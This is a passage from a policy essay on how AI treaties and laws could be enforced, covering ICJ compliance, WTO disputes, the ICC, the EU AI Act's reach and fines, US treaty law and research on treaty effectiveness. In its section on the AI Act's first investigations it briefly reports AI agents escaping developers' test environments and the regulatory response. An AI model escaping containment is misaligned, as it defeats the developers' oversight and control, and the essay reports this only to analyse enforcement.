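According to Garay and colleagues, the Security Council has never used its Article 94 power to enforce a judgment. If State A were the United States or China, it could veto any attempt, and an ally on the Council might veto one for a smaller state. A country that hosted foreign data centres and had no such ally would be more exposed, since the Council could in principle order sanctions against it.

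### How often states obey the court

Open defiance on this scale is unusual. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Constanze Schulte, which found that states had openly and wilfully disregarded only four judgments, including one in the Nicaragua case. After many ordinary judgments, the losing state pays or withdraws. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica $378,890.59 for environmental damage in March 2018, and Libya pulled its troops out of a disputed strip of Chad within months of losing the case over it in 1994.

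The overall compliance rate depends on who counts and how. Garay and colleagues report a study that found apparent full compliance with 80% of decisions from 1946 to 1987, but with only 60% from 1987 to 2004. In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb examines 20 final judgments from about a decade and counts five with full compliance, four with partial compliance, four with none and five that imposed no obligation, which leaves two unaccounted for. States complied at least partly with nine of the 13 that she classifies as imposing an obligation. One of the four failures concerned whaling. Japan ended the programme that the judges had condemned, but then started a new one. It is debatable whether that was defiance, and Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, notes that compliance is hard to determine.

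Even the higher compliance figures are probably a poor guide to an AI case. States mostly consent to litigation when they can tolerate losing, so the cases that reach judgment are not a representative sample of international disputes. A border judgment can also suit both governments, because they can blame the judges for a compromise. A state that believed a training run would decide its military position would be under much greater pressure to disobey.

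Webb finds a better record under the law of the sea, where states appear to have complied in all but one of 15 cases. She suggests this may be because the disputes were often technical and concerned a single issue. This is mildly encouraging for AI rules, since whether a run exceeded a computing limit is also a narrow technical question. But the exception was China's rejection of a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, the case in which a great power had the most at stake.

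Sometimes a government wants to comply with a judgment but its own legal system prevents it. In 2004 the ICJ told the United States to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not informed of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to carry out the judgment, but the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that neither the judgment nor the president's order bound them, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August. State A's government could be in a similar position if it lost at the ICJ but had no statute allowing it to stop the developer.

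Garay and colleagues want more states to enforce the court's decisions. They argue that a country which ignores a judgment damages the peaceful settlement of disputes for all states, so any state, not just the winner, may respond with countermeasures such as suspending obligations it owes to the offender. Chip-exporting countries could then act together against State A even if they had taken no part in the case. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether states that have suffered no direct injury may take countermeasures. Allowing them to do so would also do little about unequal power, since few governments would want a trade conflict with the United States or China on another state's behalf.

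### Advisory opinions

A group of states that cannot sue State A could ask the General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion from the ICJ. The Assembly and the Security Council may put any legal question to the court, and other UN bodies may ask about matters within their own work. The process does not require any state's consent, and no state can veto a request in the Assembly. The opinion is not binding, but governments and judges treat it as an authoritative account of what the law already requires.

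The court's opinion on climate change, delivered on 23 July 2025, is the most useful precedent for AI. The General Assembly requested it in March 2023 after a campaign led by Vanuatu. Asharq Al-Awsat's *In Landmark Opinion, World Court Says Countries Must Address Climate Change Threat* (2025) gives the main conclusion in its headline. The judges held that states have duties under the climate treaties and customary law, and must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. They added that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies.

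The opinion gave claimants in national courts a new authority to cite and vulnerable countries a stronger argument in negotiations. It has not changed the policy of the governments most opposed to cutting emissions. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention. By the judges' reasoning, a state that leaves a treaty still has its duties under customary law. But other states cannot easily take the United States to the court over those duties, because it no longer has a standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction.

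Some opinions take effect slowly. In 2019 the court advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as rapidly as possible. The British government rejected the conclusion at first, then signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand sovereignty to Mauritius. Diplomatic pressure and the future of a military base on the islands also influenced that decision.

The General Assembly could ask what existing law requires of a state whose companies develop AI systems that might cause serious harm abroad. An answer like the one on climate would give every government a duty to supervise its developers, even without an AI treaty. But the judges might decline to answer if they saw the question as a way to try State A without its consent. The climate opinion also took almost 28 months, so this procedure is better suited to clarifying the law than to stopping a particular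 training run.

### The World Trade Organization's dispute system

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes consent to the jurisdiction of its dispute panels a condition of membership. The losing side cannot block a ruling by itself, because the members adopt every panel report unless they all agree not to. From 1995, a standing Appellate Body heard appeals.

The system depended on governments continuing to appoint its judges by consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked appointments under presidents of both parties. One of its complaints was that the Appellate Body treated its own interpretations as precedent and so took over a power that belonged to the member governments. Garay and colleagues quote this position from a 2020 report by the US Trade Representative. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear an appeal, so a losing state can leave a case unresolved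 indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

A similar system for AI would guarantee State B a hearing, and State A would know in advance that it could lose trade if it breached the rules. But the retaliation that the WTO authorises would suit AI poorly, because it can only match the trade that the winner has lost and normally does not cover losses from before the ruling. If a forbidden training run were worth 100 to State A and State B lost 60 in trade as a result, retaliation of 60 would not deter State A even if detection were certain. Retaliation can also fail when the winner has a small market. In 2007, Antigua and Barbuda won the right to retaliate against the United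 States, at $21 million a year, in a dispute over online gambling, but its market was too small to force a change in American law.

Existing trade law could make an AI treaty harder to enforce. If State B and its allies stopped selling chips to State A, State A might bring its own complaint at the WTO, as China did in 2022 over American export controls on semiconductors. State B could invoke the national security exception, but WTO panels have claimed the power to review how governments use it, and the United States rejects that claim. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance that trade restrictions against a violator are lawful.

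### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which is also in The Hague but separate from the ICJ, can try individuals, but not companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It normally has jurisdiction if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one, and the Security Council can refer other situations to it. The United States, China and Russia are not members.

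The ICC relies on governments to make arrests. In March 2025 the Philippines detained its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on an ICC warrant and flew him to The Hague. Duterte had lost power and quarrelled with his successor. Mongolia, an ICC member, had a duty to arrest Vladimir Putin, whom the court has wanted since 2023, when he visited in September 2024. It let him go home. Putin still ruled Russia, Mongolia's much stronger neighbour.

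The ICC's current statute does not make a large training run a crime. Members could amend it to add such a crime, but the amendment would not apply to the citizens or territory of a member that rejected it. The court might have jurisdiction over an American executive who ran a forbidden project in a data centre in a member state that had accepted the amendment, but not if the executive ran the project in California.

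Criminal liability would still put direct pressure on the person who decides to start the run, which neither the ICJ nor the WTO can do. A fine or a trade sanction may look small beside what a company or a state hopes to gain from a more powerful model. An executive receives only part of that gain but would personally serve the prison sentence. Even a warrant that State A refused to enforce could keep the executive from travelling to any country willing to make the arrest. This would probably worry the head of a global company more than an official in a secret military programme, who may not need to travel.

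## How far national and European Union law reaches foreign AI developers

Unlike the courts in The Hague, a national court can send bailiffs to a company's office or have the police arrest its managers. Court-enforced AI law therefore exists mainly inside states and in the European Union, whose rules the courts of its 27 members apply as their own law, but there is little of it even there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The study did not cover the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

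### A developer with nothing to seize

A state can extend its laws to training runs in another state if it has a sufficient link to them, such as harm they cause on its territory. But under the principle stated in the *Lotus* case, its officials cannot enforce those laws in the other state without that state's consent.

European regulators have had trouble enforcing EU law against Clearview AI, a New York company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it, and there is no public sign that it has paid. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable, which would probably matter most to them if they wanted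 to travel to Europe.

The regulators cannot rely on American courts to collect their fines, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign ones. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Governments can agree exceptions by treaty. Damages are easier to collect abroad than fines, since many American courts will enforce a foreign judgment that awards compensation to a private person. If a foreign developer's agents attacked a company in State B, the company might therefore be able to collect damages even if State B's regulator could not collect a fine.

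OpenAI and Anthropic are much more exposed to EU enforcement than Clearview. Both have offices in Dublin and paying customers across Europe, so they have business there that the EU could restrict.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time. A developer in California or Beijing that offers its model to customers in Spain therefore has to comply. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act also created the role of authorised representative. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint one inside it to give the authorities a point of contact.

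The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models may pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. 1848's copy of the European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the harms these providers must address.

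The threshold resembles the limit in the example treaty, but crossing it only brings extra duties. A developer may train a model of any size, provided it then manages the risks of offering the model in Europe.

The Act also has exclusions like those in the Council of Europe's convention. It does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, or AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even a developer based in Paris could therefore do a very large training run for the French army without being subject to the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

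### Information, evaluation, withdrawal and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to take safety measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers safety commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

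A provider that refuses any of this risks a fine under *Article 101*, as does one that breaks the Act's rules intentionally or negligently. The highest possible fine is

F = the larger of 3% × T and €15 million

where T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so the ceiling is €600 million. For a company with €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the ceiling is €15 million. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

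The maximum fine is a smaller share of turnover for the biggest developers. It is 3% for the larger company, or about 11 days of sales, compared with 15% for the smaller company, whose maximum is €15 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is also a smaller share of current turnover for companies that are growing fast. If the larger company's turnover tripled to €60 billion in the year of the fine, its maximum fine would still be €600 million, or 1% of that year's turnover.

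Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to reply. An implementing regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces, adds rules on access to the case file and on time limits. The provider can also challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the fine stands, national authorities can collect it anywhere in the EU under their ordinary procedures for enforcing debts. The rules are therefore fully enforceable in court, but only against money and property within the EU's reach.

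The EU has given some other AI rules stronger penalties. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), people can also enforce the ban in court without waiting for a regulator.

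### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since his firm represents providers that have to answer such requests. Some requests were about security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

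The harder test concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in the summer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Citing that report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

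Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply because the companies were still testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. The Act's text only partly supports this view. It does cover "testing in real world conditions", but defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, which does not easily fit an accidental break-in.

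The Commission may have a better argument if the model was already on sale in Europe, because its provider then had a duty to assess and reduce the risks it posed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another possible argument from people familiar with the investigation, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would require the broadest reading of the Act, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to ask the Court of Justice whether the research exemption allows it.

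Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their answers. By then, no fine on a provider of general-purpose models under the Act, or order to restrict or withdraw a model, had become public. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, but the AI Office has a lot to supervise. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

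Enforcement also carries political risks. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tensions. The Commission may therefore have to weigh each fine against the risk of new American tariffs.

### Sales in Europe and training elsewhere

Losing the European market could hurt a developer much more than a fine. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion earns a quarter of it in the EU, withdrawal puts €5 billion a year at stake, more than eight times the maximum fine. (The loss of profit would be smaller, since the company would also save the cost of serving those customers.)

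ChatGPT's suspension in Italy is an example of exclusion. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The service returned about four weeks later, after the company had given users more information and more control over their data. The order changed what OpenAI offered in Italy, but the company could continue working on new models on its computers in the United States throughout.

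In the example treaty, State B complains about the training run itself. Suppose State B is an EU member and the developer in State A trains a very large model that it never offers in Europe. The developer could use the model only for its own research, or give it to State A's armed forces. The AI Act would not apply, because nobody has placed the model on the EU market. If the developer later wanted to sell the model in Europe, the Commission could examine it, but only after the training run had ended.

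### Whether companies apply EU rules worldwide

The main counter-argument is that companies often follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere because separate versions cost too much. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection regulation to its customers in all countries. In 2023, Apple put the USB-C port that an EU law was about to require into the iPhones it sold worldwide, though neither company had to make these changes outside Europe.

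It is less clear that AI companies will behave in the same way, and Schwab and colleagues review both sides of the dispute. One side argues that data protection law forced companies to rebuild their systems, and that it then made no economic sense to keep a weaker version for other countries. On this view, AI is different because the expensive part is the model, and a developer can keep it identical everywhere while giving Europeans fuller documents. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models mostly apply to the model itself. It expects companies that sign the code to follow it worldwide because a different model for each market would cost too much.

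The second argument is the stronger one for frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and a developer that has tested whether a model can help with biological weapons, or improved the security around its weights, has no reason to undo that work for American customers. But these companies had promised similar tests before the Act applied to them, so this does not prove a worldwide effect.

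A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from Europe its next models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation, and it released them elsewhere. Because developers have this option, the Brussels effect is a poor substitute for a limit on training. If the EU banned the sale of any model above a certain size, a developer could sell Europeans a smaller one and train the large one at home. The EU could try to prevent this by refusing all products from a developer that exceeds the limit anywhere, but it would need new legislation and would probably face a trade dispute with the developer's home state.

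### State laws in America

American states are the authorities closest to many of the leading developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

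California's attorney general can easily take a developer based in the state to court, but the law the court can apply is weak. SB 53 does not limit the size of a training run, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Congress could also override both state laws with a federal statute.

### The EU's power over its own members

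The EU can also take a government to court, which is closer to what State B would want to do to State A. Every member accepts the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice by joining and cannot opt out of it case by case. If the Commission believes a government has broken EU law, it sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion before bringing an infringement case. The first judgment normally just declares the breach. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can return to the court, which may impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

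Hungary has tested the EU Court of Justice's power to fine member states more severely than most. In December 2020 the court ruled that Hungary had unlawfully detained asylum seekers and made it almost impossible to apply for asylum. Hungary closed the detention zones on its border but made most people begin their application at its embassies in Belgrade or Kyiv. In June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of further delay. Refusing to comply for a year after that judgment cost Hungary €565 million.

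Viktor Orbán's government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. In June 2025, four and a half years after the first judgment, Hungary still had not changed the rules. The EU could collect the penalty without enforcing it inside Hungary, but this did not make the government comply, because it saw a political advantage in resisting.

Poland gave way further after the court ordered it in October 2021 to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. The Polish government also refused to pay and lost EU funds. It abolished the chamber in 2022, and the court halved the penalty the next year because Poland had partly complied. The Commission was withholding much larger sums from Poland's pandemic recovery funds at the same time, so the daily penalty cannot alone explain Poland's concessions.

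The EU could enforce an AI treaty against its member states if the EU itself joined. Agreements the EU concludes bind its member states as well as its institutions. In 2004 the Court of Justice found that France had broken EU law by failing to protect a saltwater lagoon from a power station's discharges, in breach of a Mediterranean pollution treaty that both France and the EU had joined. The Commission could therefore bring a similar case over the Council of Europe's AI convention once it is in force, at least where the subject falls within the EU's powers. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. A country can also leave the EU, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, though it would give up far more than a dispute over AI is normally worth.

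### How a treaty gets into a national court

A treaty can usually stop a developer only if a national court can apply it, and countries differ in how they allow this. In the Netherlands, treaty provisions that are clear enough to bind everyone take effect without a separate statute and prevail over conflicting Dutch laws. In the United Kingdom, a treaty gives people no rights or duties in court until Parliament passes an act that does so.

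The United States is between the two. Its constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but the president can ratify one only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate approved the ban on chemical weapons by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. Two years later, the treaty banning all nuclear tests received only 48 votes. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by seeking ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, as they usually do for trade agreements, but senators might object to that route for arms control.

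A judge may be unable to apply a treaty even after the Senate has consented to it. American courts distinguish "self-executing" treaties, which work as domestic law at once, from those that need a statute first. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, asked for the review that the International Court of Justice had ordered for him and other Mexican prisoners. In the UN Charter, the United States "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by six votes to three, holding that this commitment was not self-executing.

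Chief Justice John Roberts read "undertakes to comply" as a promise of future action by the political branches, not as an instruction to American judges. He noted that the Charter's remedy for a breach is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and doubted that the government had meant to let its own courts decide whether to comply. He also held that the president could not turn the promise into domestic law alone, because making law is Congress's task. All sides agreed that the United States had an international obligation to comply. Bills to carry out that obligation failed to pass, and in 2009 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the court's order to prevent Medellín's execution.

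Under the decision, whether American courts would enforce an AI treaty depends partly on its wording. If the United States joined the example treaty and the text said that each party "undertakes to prevent" oversized training runs, an American judge would probably refuse to stop such a run on that basis alone. A clause declaring the limit directly applicable in national courts would help. But lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, so prosecuting an executive would still require an act of Congress.

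In 1998, the year after the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, Congress passed a statute to implement it. The statute made it a crime for private persons to make or use chemical weapons and provided for international inspections of American chemical plants. A similar statute for an AI treaty would let a federal court order a developer in California to stop, and marshals could enforce the order. A later Congress could repeal the statute, and American judges would have to follow the repeal even if it put the United States in breach of the AI treaty.

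## Whether binding treaties are obeyed better than soft law

Treaties usually take far more time and effort than declarations. The extra effort is worthwhile only if states behave better under treaties than under soft law. Whether they do is hard to measure, because states choose which treaties to join.

### Why high compliance can mean little

If ten states join a treaty limiting training runs and nine comply, compliance is 90%. But if eight of them would have stayed below the limit anyway, the treaty has changed the conduct of only one state. Comparing members with outsiders can be even more misleading. If two of ten outsiders also stay below the limit, members comply 70 percentage points more often, although the treaty accounts for only ten of those points.

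Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this selection problem to a drug trial in which sick and healthy people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. She studies Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. From 1967 to 1997, governments that had not accepted the article restricted payments in 76% of yearly observations, compared with 26% for those that had. But the Fund encourages governments to remove their restrictions before they accept. Among governments that later accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before acceptance.

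In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, even after allowing for measurable differences between countries. Von Stein also tried to correct for motives that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. She concluded that the legal commitment had little power of its own to constrain states.

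In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) put von Stein's estimate at 13 points. They attributed most of the gap between 27 and 13 to changes in her model other than the correction for selection, especially in how it handled time. When they reran her model for countries that had last restricted payments a year earlier, that correction lowered the estimate only from 16.4 to 12.9 points. They then compared members with similar non-members and found an effect close to the original one.

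Simmons and Hopkins also point out that a treaty can screen out states that don't intend to comply and still constrain those that join. A government that has staked its reputation on a promise has an extra reason to keep it when circumstances change. And if a government reforms so that it can join, the treaty may deserve credit for those earlier reforms. That is reasonable, but giving the treaty credit requires knowing whether the government would have reformed anyway. These estimates are not strictly comparable with the raw gap of 50 points, but they suggest that something other than the treaty caused much of that gap.

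### What a review of 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews statistical evidence on treaties in many fields. The team screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. They pooled the results of the 82 studies that gave enough detail, which provided 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

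The studies had measured very different things, such as pollution, child labour and trade. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, as Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, explain. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

A treaty that cut pollution by 2% with a standard error of 0.5 would have a Z of 4, while one that cut it by 10% with a standard error of 5 would have a Z of only 2. The method therefore measures how clearly researchers detected an effect rather than how large or valuable it was.

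Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit on average for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

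Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better, but those with complaint procedures, oversight bodies or transparency rules did not. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, study co-author Mathieu Poirier describes an enforcement mechanism as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. The team's earlier research protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, also listed "naming and shaming", so the category may include measures much milder than a fine.

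The team also found larger effects for treaties that fewer countries had negotiated, and in studies that measured effects at signature. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties entered into force. He believes treaties influence governments mainly through the contacts and expectations that negotiation creates. If so, the Council of Europe's AI convention may already have had much of whatever effect it will have. But the IMF case suggests another explanation, that governments sign when they are already changing their policies.

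### How far the review can be trusted

The result for enforcement is an association, and the selection problem could explain part of it, because governments accept penalties more readily in treaties they expect to keep. Members that want to break a treaty might leave it if a penalty were added.

Some treaties can also have worked even if the average effect is near zero, and researchers may find no measurable effect because their data are weak. Almost every state has joined the children's rights convention, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with its members. Other studies of human rights treaties have been more favourable, but Chilton and Posner (2018) argue in *Treaties and Human Rights* that long-term trends may explain the improvements they found. If governments everywhere are becoming less violent, countries will look better after ratifying a treaty even if it did nothing.

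The favourable result for trade needs similar caution. In the Poirier and Hoffman summary, two of the largest beneficial effects on social outcomes, less child labour and easier migration, are attributed to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. Yet when researchers added WTO membership to statistical models of outcomes with almost no theoretical link to trade, such as whether a country has a legislature, they found a significant relationship about a third of the time. Countries that join trade agreements evidently differ from others in ways that the usual control variables do not capture.

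The review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are among the closest precedents for a deal on AI between the United States and China. It also compares having a treaty with not having one, so its poor results for many treaties are no evidence that soft law would have done better.

### Whether breaches need help or punishment

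In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They accept that nobody can prove this, since there is no obvious way to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against the years in which it respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They still find the assumption plausible because states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and because officials who follow an established rule don't have to keep reassessing its advantages and disadvantages.

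Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous treaties, states' lack of capacity to carry them out, or social and economic changes that states cannot control. Their remedies are clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They regard sanctions as expensive, difficult to organise and of doubtful use. They also think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, and that this level depends on the interests the treaty protects.

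In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply with treaties but explain this differently. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, but the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. They argue that governments likewise choose promises they can keep without much enforcement. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

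Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country suspends its own cuts. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the assumed payoffs, a suspension lasting two periods can sustain a 5% cut, but even a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Other payoffs would give other figures, but deeper agreements would still need heavier punishment.

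The two theories would both predict good compliance with a computing limit set far above anyone's plans. They disagree about a limit that would stop the next generation of models:

- **Ambiguity and incapacity.** On the Chayes view, many breaches would follow from disputes over what counts as a single training run, or from a shortage of inspectors who understand data centres. New methods might also let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so that the limit no longer matched the danger. A technical body that clarified the rules and trained regulators would prevent much of the trouble.
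- **Temptation.** On the view of Downs and colleagues, the most serious breaches would come from capable governments that understood the limit perfectly and expected a large gain from exceeding it. Clearer definitions would make those breaches easier to prove but would not remove the motive.

The first theory would gain support if mainly states with small, inexperienced regulators broke the limit, and the second if mainly states with leading developers did. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution gives the Chayes view little support. The protocol's targets were clear, governments had enough time to meet them, and states with more political capacity did not comply better.

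Each theory probably fits a different group of states. A country that only hosts foreign data centres may want to comply but need help doing so. The United States and China already have the expertise, and whether they comply depends mainly on what they would gain from a breach and what they would lose if caught.

### Environmental promises with and without legal force

In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006) compared efforts to protect the North Sea, reduce cross-border air pollution and limit fisheries subsidies. They found that states agreed on ambitious norms more easily through soft law. They thought this was due more to soft law's flexibility than to the reasons many people assume, which are that governments can skip ratification and need not worry about the cost of complying.

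The flexibility of soft law can help, as the North Sea shows. In 1987, ministers from the eight countries around it issued a non-binding declaration promising to cut their nutrient discharges by about half by 1995, without having to wait for the wider group of Atlantic states that made the binding rules. Most of the eight later met the target for phosphorus but missed the one for nitrogen, much of which runs off farmland and is harder to control. Still, Skjærseth and colleagues' cases mostly support the usual view that states implement hard law more reliably, although soft-law bodies can also set up strict reviews.

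Uncertainty gives governments another reason to promise less in a treaty. Suppose a government thinks it can cut pollution by somewhere between 10% and 30%, depending on the economy. It might promise 10% in a treaty and 25% in a declaration. If it then cuts pollution by 20%, it has complied with the treaty but missed the declaration's target. Compliance rates therefore tend to make binding law look more effective than soft law. The higher target could also encourage officials to try harder, in which case soft law would have had the larger effect even though the government missed the target.

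Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Soltvedt's *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?* examines how Norway carried out six non-binding recommendations from the Arctic Council, a forum of Arctic states, and challenges the belief that governments neglect such texts. But Norway has money, capable officials and its own reasons to protect the Arctic, so the finding may not hold for other governments.

The World Health Organization's code on recruiting foreign health workers had less success. When rich countries recruit doctors and nurses from abroad, poorer countries lose them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* covers four high-income countries four years after the code's adoption. Most of the people interviewed said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation.

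Air pollution rules in Europe allow a direct test of enforcement. Some states were subject to both a UN agreement, the Sofia Protocol, and a European Union directive. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares how emissions changed over time in states subject to different rules. The directive reduced emissions more, and the protocol's apparent success came from the overlapping EU law. The article calls the protocol "soft", but it is a binding treaty, so the comparison is between hard law with strong enforcement and hard law without it. The article gives the EU's ability to enforce its rules as a likely reason for the difference, but adds that states' enthusiasm for regulation also helps explain the results.

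### From Kyoto to Paris

Climate negotiators have tried both binding and non-binding targets on a problem where compliance is expensive. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding emission targets for 2008 to 2012. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is also a binding treaty, but it lets each government choose its own target and does not require the government to meet it.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
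|---|---|---|
| **Emission targets** | Binding, negotiated, and only for industrialised countries | Chosen by each government, with no legal duty to achieve them |
| **Main procedural duty** | Report emissions under common rules | Submit a new target every five years and report on progress |
| **Response to a missed target** | Make up the excess plus 30% in the next period | No penalty |
| **Participation** | The United States never ratified, and developing countries had no targets | Almost every state joined, but the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

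Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above that level. The government estimated that buying enough emission credits to comply would cost around C$14 billion, and in December 2011 it announced that Canada would withdraw from the treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first commitment period ended.

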